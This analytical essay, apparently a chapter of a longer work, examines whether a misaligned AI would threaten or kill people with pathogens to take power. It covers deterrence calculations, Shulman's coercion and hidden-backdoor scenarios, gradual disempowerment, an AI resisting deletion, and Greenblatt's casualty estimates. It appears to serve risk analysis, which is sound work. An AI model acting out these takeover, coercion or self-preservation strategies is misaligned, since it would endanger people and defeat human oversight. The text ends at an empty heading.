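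### When people should resist

A simple calculation shows what matters to the people deciding. Let L be the loss they would suffer if the AI carried out its threat, D the cost of conceding, and t the probability that the AI would carry out the threat if they resisted. They do better to resist when:

tL < D

Suppose people would lose 100 units of value in an attack (L) and 40 by conceding to the AI's demand (D). They should resist if the probability that the AI would attack in response (t) is below 0.4. The AI therefore doesn't have to convince them that it would certainly attack, since a 41 per cent chance would make conceding the better choice.

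An AI's dependence on people lowers t, the chance that it carries out its threat. For a self-sufficient AI, t might be 60 per cent. People would then lose 60 on average by resisting and 40 by conceding, so they would do better to concede. If the AI needed people to keep its servers running, t might be only 10 per cent. People would then do better to resist, because they would lose only 10 on average.

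However, dependence restrains an AI only while it has something left to lose, so t may rise if people resist by starting to delete it. They could keep t lower by giving the AI a reason to hold back, such as a promise to store its files instead of erasing them. The AI would have to believe that promise, so people also face the problem of assurance.

The calculation also assumes that resistance works. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the shutdown fails and people lose 40 even if the AI never releases the pathogen. The expected loss from resisting is then 20 + 80t, and people should resist only if t is below 0.25. Shutting down computers that hospitals and power companies rely on would also do harm, which would lower the threshold further.

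An AI could also make a series of small demands. If t was 0.1, people would expect to lose 10 by resisting and only 5 by leaving the AI alone for a year, so conceding would look better. But during that year the AI might build enough robots to raise t to 0.6, and then demand a further concession worth 40, which people would accept because resisting would be worse. They would lose 45 in total by conceding now, so they should resist. Shulman's opening demand is dangerous because it would give the AI time to stop needing people.

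### What betrayal does to the calculation

So far D has assumed that the AI keeps its word. If the AI might take the concession and kill people anyway, which is a loss of 100, D's expected loss from conceding is higher. The table shows how this raises the threshold for resisting.

| Chance that the AI breaks its promise | Expected cost of conceding | People should resist if t is below |
|---|---|---|
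| 0% | 40 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 55 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 70 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 85 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.00 |

If people were sure that the AI would kill them even after they conceded, they would have nothing to gain by giving in. A coercive AI therefore has to convince people that it will carry out its threat if they refuse and spare them if they comply. It is hard to do both, because the willingness to kill billions of people that makes the threat believable also makes people less likely to trust a promise to spare them.

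Patel's objection concerns a different harm. Governments might regard permanent loss of power as almost as bad as mass death, even if the AI kept every promise. If D were 90, they should resist whenever t was below 0.9. Shulman's account of what would follow a surrender supports a high value for D. He argues that an AI controlling a country could watch everybody in it through phones, cameras and microphones, so any rebellion would fail. People who surrendered hoping to fight back later might therefore never be able to.

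However, the person who decides may not bear the average cost. A head of government might care more about being alive next week than about the freedom of people in the next century. Shulman says an AI could also threaten individual leaders, whose personal t and L might be much higher than their country's. An AI could therefore win a concession that was bad for nearly everyone except the leaders who made it.

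### Protection for those who surrender

Shulman suggests that an AI could release a pathogen and give a countermeasure only to those who surrendered, combining coercion with an actual biological attack. People would know that the AI would carry out its threat because they could see others dying. Its promise to protect those who surrendered would also be more credible, because people could see it being kept. Shulman finds it plausible that many people, and even whole states, would surrender in these circumstances.

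The offer could divide people who would do better to resist together. For example, suppose a country would lose 100 units if it resisted alone, 40 if it surrendered, and 30 if all countries resisted and defeated the AI. Every government would prefer united resistance, but one that expected the others to surrender would surrender too, because resisting alone would be far worse. Governments that had agreed in advance to act together, and trusted one another to do it, would be harder to divide.

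The AI's offer would also lose much of its value if human scientists could provide protection themselves. If the pathogen changed and people needed new protection, the AI would have continuing power over those who had surrendered. But that possibility would also give people a reason to doubt, before surrendering, that they would stay safe.

Besides protection, an AI could offer technology. Shulman suggested it might approach countries that were behind in AI, promise to help them catch up, and ask for workers and infrastructure in return. Each country would know that another might accept if it refused. Patel hoped no government would be foolish enough to take such a deal. Shulman replied that the AI could provide some benefits immediately, so that a country could check them. It could also argue that treating its partners well afterwards would require little from it.

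His historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, which shows that a small, technologically superior force can get other people to do most of its fighting. Most of the forces that overthrew the empire were local people who resented its rule, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies as well. Unlike the Aztecs' enemies, governments today could learn from this famous betrayal, and those that remembered it would have reason to put the risk of a broken promise well above zero.

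### Why pathogens make poor deterrents

Strategists debated whether biological weapons could deter attacks as nuclear weapons do long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The political scientist Susan Martin argued that biological weapons would allow even small states to deter major powers from intervening against them. She expected a "biological revolution" that would affect world affairs more profoundly than the nuclear one, because more states could get the weapons. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Gregory Koblentz (2004) accepted that biological weapons could kill as many people as nuclear weapons under the right conditions, but denied that they would deter in the same way.

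Koblentz mainly objects that secrecy conflicts with making a threat. A biological weapon works best against people who do not expect it, so its owner has a strong reason to hide it, but people must know about a weapon to fear it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Commanders had permission to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or they lost contact with their leaders. The United States and Israel learned of this only in 1995. North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed that its new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully.

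Both cases are failures of communication, so they don't show how a government would respond to a biological threat it heard and believed. An AI would also have less reason than a state to stay silent. States hide biological weapons programmes partly because treaties ban them and other countries condemn them, but an AI already fighting humanity would have no diplomatic reputation to protect.

The AI would still have a strategic reason for secrecy. In a shorter version of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Koblentz points out that the superpowers could show off their nuclear forces because doing so did not help the other side defend itself. An AI that proved what its pathogen could do would show scientists what to prepare for. Patel imagined a demonstration with a harmless but unmistakable agent, such as one that turned everybody blue. That would show that the AI could reach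 people, but not that it could kill them, and it would also warn governments.

People can improve their defences once they know about a threat. In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the United States began a programme to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers and health workers against smallpox, which it feared an enemy might use. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of a planned 440,000 civilians. Even a rich government with a vaccine in stock may therefore protect its soldiers much faster than its civilians.

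Suppose L starts at 100, t is 0.6, and preparations reduce L by 10 per cent a month. At first, the expected loss from resisting is 60, compared with 40 from conceding. After four months, L is about 66 and the expected loss from resisting is about 39, so the threat no longer works. The AI could try to develop a new pathogen, or it could use the time to become self-sufficient, which would raise t. Measures that work against many diseases, such as masks and isolation, would be especially valuable because people could use them without knowing exactly what the AI had made.

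### Uncertain effects

Koblentz also contrasts the predictable effects of nuclear explosions with the delayed and variable effects of disease. Governments have tested nuclear weapons many times, but nobody can realistically test a biological weapon's effect on a population without experimenting on people. A state that attacks first can choose favourable conditions, but one that retaliates may have to use its weapons when and where it can.

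If people thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that the pathogen would do what the AI claimed, and that otherwise it would do little harm, L would fall from 100 to 50 and they should resist if t was below 0.8. But if they counted the possible loss as 1,000 instead of 100, the same 50 per cent chance would make L 500. With D still at 40, they should concede unless t was below 0.08. Martin's side of the argument is strongest here, because an unreliable threat can still deter if the possible harm is great enough.

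In a related debate, the researcher Seth Baum suggested that non-contagious biological weapons might replace some nuclear weapons, to avoid the risk of a nuclear winter. Three critics, including Koblentz, replied that the effects were too unpredictable. Baum answered in *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that countries could combine several kinds of weapon, including small nuclear arsenals. A contagious pathogen would be even less predictable than the weapons Baum proposed. But since an AI would not fall ill, it could threaten a worldwide epidemic more credibly than a state could, provided it did not need the people who would die.

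It can also be hard to tell who caused an outbreak. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* argues that engineered weapons undermine deterrence altogether because they are so variable and so difficult to attribute. Anonymity might protect an attacker, but an AI that makes a threat has to say who it is and what it wants. Even if people complied, they might mistake a natural outbreak a month later for the AI breaking its word. Koblentz warns that a third party could similarly start a war between states by making an attack look like someone else's work.

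### What states have done

If pathogens were a good substitute for nuclear weapons, states that could not get nuclear weapons should have pursued biological weapons instead. Horowitz and Narang tested this in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, using data on which states had pursued or possessed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They found that states tended to pursue the different kinds together rather than substitute one for another. States that acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in biological and chemical weapons, and some gave them up.

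Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, criticised their data because many published claims about secret programmes rested on vague allegations, often from the American government, which later writers repeated until they looked like established facts. He examined 42 alleged chemical programmes and 21 alleged biological ones between 1946 and 2010, and concluded that about half of the accused states had never pursued or possessed such weapons. Among the biological programmes, only the American and Soviet ones explicitly aimed to match the death toll of nuclear weapons. He found that states generally wanted chemical and biological weapons to deter an enemy from using the same kind of weapon, or to help their forces against a stronger opponent.

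States' choices are therefore some evidence that pathogens are poor tools of coercion, but an AI would have different options. A government with enough money and engineers could build a nuclear weapon, while an AI without factories might prefer even an inferior biological threat to none. Few states have seriously tried to build the kind of weapon Shulman describes, so there is little history to show how well such a threat would work.

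### A threat exposes the AI

An AI that threatens people reveals that it is hostile, so it loses the help they could have given it if it had hidden its hostility. Governments could then search for its copies, stop work on new data centres and inspect the factories it had helped to design. The threat would have to deter all of these measures, not just an order to shut the AI down.

Frightened governments may also strike before they are sure of the facts. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some in the administration doubted the intelligence, but the national security adviser asked what they would say if they spared the factory and nerve gas later appeared in the New York subway. Koblentz uses the episode to show how a government might respond if terrorists had biological weapons,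 which he considers an even greater danger. An AI that made a threat before it had a working weapon could provoke the shutdown it was trying to avoid.

People might instead find out about the weapon before the AI is ready to announce it. Senior officials defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989 and 1992, and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected in 1995. An AI's human helpers or other AI systems might also defect. Defenders could then prepare without telling the AI what they knew.

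If an undiscovered AI announced a threat, people would start looking for it, which would make waiting riskier. An AI that people had already found would lose much less by making a threat openly. Biological coercion therefore suits an AI better as a last resort than as an opening move. But an AI can't prepare such a threat at the last moment, so it would have to take the risks of preparation while still hidden.

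### Mutual destruction and copies of an AI

During the Cold War, each superpower had reason not to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Shulman thinks the threat of mutual destruction might deter a misaligned AI much less, since he expects it to care little about losing any single copy. Patel compared the copies to worker ants, which readily die to save a queen who can pass on their genes.

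In a passage quoted by Isegoria, Schelling wrote that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Such a threat could work against an AI with aims of its own, because it has something to lose even if it feels no pain. For example, an AI that wants to make money for the next thousand years may care little about losing one copy of itself, but it would care a great deal about losing every chance to make money.

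Threatening to delete an AI's copies is a weak threat. If an AI had 1,000 copies and people had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one would almost certainly survive. But the surviving copies would need hardware to run on. If the AI had only five facilities from which it could rebuild, and people had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one facility survived would be about 41 per cent. The AI would therefore be more likely than not to lose everything it cared about.

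Shulman himself sets the condition that some copies of the AI must survive, along with enough infrastructure to rebuild civilisation, such as one of his industrial seeds. An AI that still depended on human workers would not meet this condition, even if people did not retaliate.

People facing a self-sufficient AI would need to be able to find and destroy the facilities it would use to rebuild, and they might struggle to keep that ability. Shulman suggests that AI could become good enough at analysing sensor data to locate hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, which countries rely on to retaliate after a surprise attack. If the AI could destroy those forces first, it would have less to fear from starting a war.

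Shulman's claim about copies is also a prediction about training, not an observation of how a hostile AI behaves. Even if training makes an AI indifferent to losing one copy, there is little reason to expect it to be indifferent to losing all of them, or to developers retraining every copy to have different goals.

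## Whether taking power requires killing people

A threat to release a pathogen works only if people stay alive to give in to it, and an AI might also take power without threatening anyone. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that the classic arguments about AI risk assume systems that could take over very easily, by many different paths. An AI with many paths would need a reason to choose one that killed people, but a weaker AI with only one workable path might have to take it even if it killed many people.

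### Machines that stop taking orders

Shulman told Patel that in the central case, people build automated factories and armies, and one day the machines ignore an order. The machines don't have to kill anyone to take power, because people have no comparable force left to fight with.

For this to happen, AI systems would first have to escape human control without anyone noticing. Shulman thinks people could lose at this point, perhaps long before they saw any sign of a takeover, because the tools that train and monitor AI are themselves software. Governments would then have to let AI run their industry. Governments might not need to build a robot army, since an AI that operated all the factories would control what the factories made.

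Patel doubted that anyone would give a single AI control over all the robots. Shulman replied that dividing control would not help if AI systems had designed every part to be vulnerable. Patel then mentioned Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, who explained in his Turing Award lecture how he could secretly access Unix machines. His example shows that designers can hide a weakness, but deceiving many governments whose rivals are looking for such weaknesses would be much harder.

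Patel also compared an AI that people trust by mistake to Lyndon Johnson, who for decades persuaded segregationist politicians that he was on their side. They helped him rise, but as president he signed the Civil Rights Act. His career shows that someone can gain power with the help of people whose aims he will later oppose. But Johnson still had to win elections and persuade Congress, and an AI that controlled an army would not have to do either.

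Shulman sees two main ways this could be avoided. Early AI systems may not develop hostile aims, and if they do, people may still get enough useful work out of them to correct those aims in time. He also thinks it is extremely important for governments to stop AI companies from racing one another. Countries face similar pressure. A country one or two years ahead of its rivals can postpone building robots that might overthrow it, but a country in a close race may feel it has to take the risk. The great powers would therefore need ways to reassure one another. Shulman thinks the concentrated chip supply chain protects people mainly by giving governments a chance to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. Keeping human soldiers, and weapons they can operate without AI, would also help.

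### Giving power away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI planning it. Societies serve people partly because societies need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. The changes reinforce one another, since whoever has economic power can influence politics and culture.

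This requires AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply than people, and enough competition that anyone who refuses to use it falls behind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did a tenth of the essential work, those people could strike, and governments would have to listen to them.

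Another paper on AI's economic effects, *Position* (2026), compares the danger to that in states funded by oil. A government funded by oil instead of taxes on workers has less reason to look after its citizens, and one funded by taxes on AI might behave the same way. *Position* goes too far in saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how they are ruled, which is a closer match for disempowerment. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass a tax on AI while governments still depend on voters.

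People could hand over a lot of work without permanently losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate decisions but keep the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. They lose power permanently only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. Elections might continue even then, but they wouldn't change anything important.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. Shulman is more optimistic and describes people keeping power through AI systems that really are on their side. A president who does not understand every science can still set science policy with honest advisers. However, this approach depends on solving the alignment problem, so it offers no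 protection against a misaligned AI that pretends to be a good adviser.

A handover of this kind might not count as a takeover, because nobody has to seize anything by force or deception, but it could still leave people just as powerless as a takeover would. Kulveit and colleagues also say that extinction might follow, for instance if people could no longer get the resources they need to live.

### Getting rich within the law

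Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, doubts that even very capable AI systems with goals unlike ours would need to overthrow anyone. He argues that they could sell their work, become far richer than people, and buy what their goals required. If people were too weak to threaten the systems, there would be little point in killing them.

Barnett also argues that AI systems would have an interest in protecting property. Younger people don't take the savings of everyone over 80, who could do little to resist, because they expect to be old themselves one day. An AI would similarly expect newer models to overtake it, and if it helped to rob people, it might encourage those models to rob it later. If their property were protected, people could live on investments and pensions even if nobody needed their work.

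For this to work, AI systems must be able to own property, rely on the courts, and earn more than they cost to run. In an online discussion with Barnett, one critic pointed out that developers could train another AI to do the same work, and competition would push down the price. If the developers also kept the earnings, the AI would have no lawful way to get rich, and Barnett's reason for it to respect the law would be much weaker.

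Another critic asked why a single AI would respect this norm if it could get away with breaking it. Barnett answered that laws against theft deal with individual thieves, whereas robbing all of humanity would take a collective decision. But AI systems could collectively decide to protect old AI models and not people, just as laws that protect pensioners' savings don't protect farm animals. Barnett thinks people are safer than animals because people can sign contracts and already belong to the legal system. That difference is real, but it protects people only while AI systems find contracts with them useful or can't easily separate people's rights from their own.

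The same route could disempower people lawfully. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies run by AI systems, considers the objection that such companies might come to control much of the economy. It answers that governments could tax them and share the money, and that people could still vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxing an AI might discourage work less than taxing a person does, because an AI may have no use for leisure. This answer assumes that governments will keep obeying voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

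Even a peaceful settlement might leave people with only a small share of the world's resources, as in the earlier bargaining example. Housing eight billion people at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4 per cent of the world's land, but farming now uses roughly a third. Barnett's optimism therefore depends on AI-driven growth making a small share enough to live on, or on institutions that protect a larger share.

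### Finding human allies

An AI could also take power by supporting some people against others. Patel gives the example of the East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another and slowly extended its power across the subcontinent. An AI would need people who were divided, something valuable to offer one side, and enough trust for that side to accept the offer.

Shulman adds that the stronger an AI can make its allies, the fewer of them it needs. It could improve their weapons and intelligence, then help them build more equipment, until attacking them became too dangerous for anyone else. Others would have a limited time to stop this, while the alliance was visible but still weak. Governments could use that time better if they had already agreed to refuse such offers and to share information about them.

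This route would leave many people alive, but it could involve a terrible war between human armies. The AI would also have a reason not to use a contagious pathogen, which would infect its allies along with their enemies. Shulman does not expect an AI to win everyone over by talking, since people resist persuasion.

### Why an AI might kill anyway

People who had lost power might try to win it back. Patel noted that the Vietcong and the Taliban outlasted American forces that had far better weapons. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that law, ethics and concern for reputation limited what they would do to suppress an insurgency. An AI might not accept those limits. But Shulman also expects an AI to be extremely good at watching people and stopping a rebellion before it spreads, which might give it less reason to kill everyone.

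Soares gives two other reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. One is that living things contain energy it could use. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning all the life on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. The other is that an AI could surround the Sun with machines to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth. Although there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take that energy and ours too.

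Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to compete with the first even if people alone could not. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever while they tried to evade surveillance.

Soares does not think being useful to an AI would protect people for long. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Many of the remaining horses were kept because people liked them. An AI that liked people might spare them for the same reason, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

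### How little it might cost to spare people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have estimated how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which would barely change how much it could eventually reach.

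Simple arithmetic supports him. If Soares's figure is right, burning all life on Earth would give an AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, after which it would need another source. The Earth also receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy.

Christiano compares this with what people spend on things they care about only a little. One trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people already spend much more than that on preserving nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore outweigh what it would gain by killing them. But a slight preference against keeping them alive, or a wish to use the Earth in particular for something else, could be just as decisive.

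Soares answered that he was writing about an AI with no such preference. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but said it might prefer to replace people with an altered version. Another commenter was more hopeful and suggested that AI systems trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of existing beings. Such a system would leave existing people alone without being motivated to create new ones.

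Several people also proposed ways to prevent a rival superintelligence without mass killing. An AI could confiscate advanced chips or destroy the technology needed to make them. One commenter doubted that eight billion people without modern technology could build a superintelligence any time soon, but admitted that most of them depend on global supply chains to survive. Confiscating the chips would be much less deadly than destroying the technology.

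An AI could also guard people instead of killing them. According to one reply, even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. This is not true of present computers, because a single leading AI chip uses several times the roughly 100 watts that a human body does. An early AI would not have the resources to guard everyone, but it might need to watch only the small number of people able to make advanced chips or train large models.

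These estimates apply to an AI that already controls far more than the Earth. While its industry is still limited to this planet, the land and energy that people use would be a large share of its resources, and it could lose a lot from a month's delay if it had rivals. Christiano thinks that conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. All the AIs together would gain almost nothing from expanding a few days sooner, but one that expanded before the others might get a much larger share.

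Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If several AIs survived, they might agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out. Barnett is also very worried about a war between AI systems, which could kill people whether or not any system aimed to kill them.

### How long the reasons to keep people would last

The clearest reason for a dependent AI to keep people alive is that it needs them to maintain the power stations and make the chips. Human allies are also useful while the AI still has human enemies. Both reasons largely disappear once robots can do the work and no human army can defeat the AI. Gains from trade with people could remain a reason to spare them for somewhat longer.

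An AI might also keep people alive because it was unsure whether it would need them later. People kept bees for honey long before they understood pollination, and if they had wiped bees out, they would have learned too late that many crops depended on them. An AI might want to study how people behave, or preserve them in case other powerful beings cared how it had treated them. Extinction would be hard to reverse, so a cautious AI could decide to put off killing people.

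This uncertainty might protect some people for longer than their labour would, but not necessarily billions. A small population might be enough for study or as insurance, and the AI would not have to let them live freely. As the AI learned more, it might also become confident that it could recreate anything useful about people. A self-sufficient AI would have a reason to spare people regardless of their usefulness only if it cared about them for their own sake or had a durable rule against killing them.

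### Illness that makes people more dependent

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a story in which an AI called Sable starts a pandemic while it still needs people. The pandemic makes people depend on AI for medical care and for the work of the sick and dead, so they choose to give AI systems more computers, robots and responsibility. The survivors all die later, once Sable no longer needs them.

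In this story the disease speeds up the transition to a world run by AI. It would have to be severe enough to create a shortage of workers, but not so severe that it shut down the factories that make chips and robots, and an AI could not count on that result.

The benefit would also have to outweigh the risk of discovery. In the earlier example of an AI that waits five years, with a 20 per cent chance each year that someone stops it, the AI has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting that long. If a pandemic cut the wait to three years, its chance would rise to 51 per cent. But if the pandemic had more than about a 36 per cent chance of exposing the AI or otherwise ruining its plan, the AI would do better to wait five years. The AI would also have to believe that companies would not automate quickly enough without a disaster.

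In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book contains little evidence for the claim in its title. The story of Sable is not evidence that an AI would act this way, but it does show that an AI that depends on human workers could have a use for illness that stopped well short of killing everyone. The objection that the AI would be destroying its own workforce applies less strongly in that case.

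### When killing would add to control

Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control if it leaves people alive, and a 99 per cent chance if it kills them. Killing them is better for the AI only if having them alive is worth less than a tenth as much to it as control. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would lose far more than that by killing them. Once it could manage without them, their labour might be worth less than a tenth, and the extra security could outweigh the loss.

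A much more powerful AI might have a 99.9999 per cent chance of keeping control with people alive and a 100 per cent chance without them. Killing everyone would raise its chance by only about one in a million, so even a very small reason to keep people alive would be enough to save them. If the AI still killed them, it would probably be for the resources they used or as a side effect of its industry, not to keep control.

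Killing people would therefore add significantly to an AI's control only if the AI no longer needed them but they could still defeat it, or could soon build something that would. Even then, killing them would have to help the AI more than taking away their weapons and chips. A race against other AIs could make killing more attractive, because disarming and guarding people would take time and equipment that the AI needed against its rivals. If AI took over armies soon after industry, as Shulman expects, people would not remain a threat for long after the AI stopped needing them.

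A pathogen is also poorly suited to such a short period. Armies would have time to respond as it spread, and the isolated crews who operate nuclear submarines and missile silos might survive. To gain control, the AI would need to disable the people who could still stop it, and a disease that killed billions might miss them.

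## Estimates of deaths in an AI takeover

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took power, about half of the people now living would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The figures are not based on data or a formal model, so they mainly reflect one informed person's judgment about the possible causes of death.

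Both figures are conditional on a takeover. Someone who thought a takeover was 10 per cent likely would get a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction by this route. Greenblatt also excludes AI systems that gain power through trade and mostly keep their side of the deals, which leaves out the lawful path Barnett describes.

The assumption also leaves out some biological attacks. An AI that still depended on people might release a pathogen that killed billions, then stop working when the power grid failed, without ever taking over. Those deaths would enter the estimate only if another AI took over later. Greenblatt's figures are therefore a poor guide to the danger from an AI that overestimates its chance of surviving an attack.

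### Three causes of death

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

Deaths from the takeover itself include people an AI kills to gain or keep power, and victims of earlier failed attempts. The rapid expansion of AI-run industry after a takeover could also kill people as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans. Finally, an AI might want people dead for its own reasons, or want to change them so much against their will that Greenblatt counts them as dead. He thinks this is unlikely, but people feature so prominently in AI training that a system might end up with strange preferences about them.

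The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, or about 25. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers humanity survives, but Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

That is about four billion of the world's eight billion people, but it averages very different outcomes. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody.

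He does not estimate how many people would die of disease, but his figures suggest an upper limit on deaths from pathogens used to win power. By his figures, even if the takeover killed nobody, industrial expansion and an AI's wish to kill people would together kill about a third of people on average. The takeover therefore adds less than 20 percentage points to the total of about 50%, and some of those deaths would come from nuclear weapons, robots and other means of fighting.

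An AI that already had power might also use a pathogen to kill people who were in the way of its factories, as in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt would count those deaths under industrial expansion. Such an AI would have many other ways to kill people, so its choice of a pathogen would matter much less to the outcome.

### Intended and unintended killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Critch and Tsimerman, classifies omnicides by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Its categories, in order, are nobody (unintentional omnicide), a state, another institution, an individual or small group, and an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one.

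In their example of unintentional omnicide, robots take over nearly all work and come to outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy. People can foresee this and protest against it, so "unintentional" means that nobody's goal is to kill people, even if everybody expects the deaths. Most of the deaths from industrial expansion in Greenblatt's estimate would fit this description.

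A biological attack would count as intentional even if the AI wanted to kill only some of the people who died. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who aims at one person and also kills bystanders has murdered them all. If an AI released a pathogen to disable a few armies and the disease then killed nearly everyone, the whole omnicide would count as intentional. Pathogens are hard to aim, so an AI that used one could easily kill far more people than it meant to.

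The order of the categories can also obscure an AI's role. If a misaligned AI persuaded terrorists to release a pathogen, and they meant to kill everyone, the case would go under individuals, but if the AI tricked people into helping unknowingly, it would go under AI. Readers who wanted to know how often misaligned AI was behind such attacks would have to check both categories.

The only pathogen in the taxonomy's scenarios belongs to a robotics company at war with governments. The company keeps a vaccine for its employees and tries to bargain with it, much as Shulman imagines an AI doing, but the bargaining fails and most people die. In the scenario about intentional killing by AI, human allies help the AI systems win a war. The AI systems kill the survivors only after robots can run the economy, and use the bodies as fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman classify these killings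 as intentional, while Greenblatt would probably classify them under industrial expansion.

### Why slight concern could be enough

Greenblatt thinks that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably through its industrial activity. But like Christiano, he argues that even a very weak reason could save them, because the AI would have to give up so little to spare them. He guesses that sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and make it forgo less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. By that estimate, an AI willing to give up a millionth of those resources to keep people alive would be willing to give up more than a thousand times what it needed to.

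People might survive in very poor conditions. Greenblatt notes that an AI with little concern for them could move them into shelters and destroy the natural world outside.

An AI might care about keeping people alive because of its own preferences, or because other beings would reward it for doing so. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who cared about humans. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, an idea from decision theory in which two parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. Such trades could protect people only if the AI took the idea seriously.

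He puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85 per cent. If it exists, he thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that slight concern exists and saves people from industrial expansion.

Slight concern for people might not be enough to protect them if the AI was very impatient, or if several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down. An AI might also never act on that concern. Greenblatt observes that human organisations rarely fulfil very small priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work. He also allows for AIs that care much more about people and AIs that do not want to expand quickly, which would lower the risk. His final guess is a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes the 15 per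 cent chance of extinction.

The argument requires an AI that would give up resources to keep people alive. An AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet still choose an extra galaxy over keeping them. A billionth of all the resources it could reach might be as much as a galaxy, so an AI with this kind of preference would let people die even if saving them took only that tiny share.

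### Why slight concern would not stop a useful attack

An AI may have to give up far more to spare people while it is still fighting for power. Suppose that killing most of humanity would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 91 per cent. Sparing them would then mean giving up 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would protect them from its factories but still kill them to win. Even an AI willing to give up a thousandth, which Greenblatt counts as a large amount of concern, would do the same.

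Deaths from the takeover itself are therefore the part of the estimate most relevant to biological weapons. If a pathogen would help an AI win, the AI's slight concern for people would do very little to protect them. People would be safer if a biological attack was likely to backfire, for instance by killing the AI's workers or allies, because then even an indifferent AI would have no reason to launch it.

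### Weaker AIs and more of them

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people because they would be less sure of winning. An AI that won only partial control might also go on to kill people who could still threaten it. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano agrees that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, and suggests they might make threats and carry them out to force people to back down.

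A pandemic would be more likely with many rogue AIs than with one, because the AIs would be in different situations. It might ruin 19 out of 20 of them by killing the workers they needed, but the twentieth might already have enough robots and gain from the disorder. One such AI would be enough to start the pandemic.

Greenblatt adds that measures that fail to prevent a takeover in the long run could still save lives. For example, people might avoid the deadliest attempts by catching weak early systems before they act, even if a stronger AI eventually takes power.

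### Would an AI care at all?

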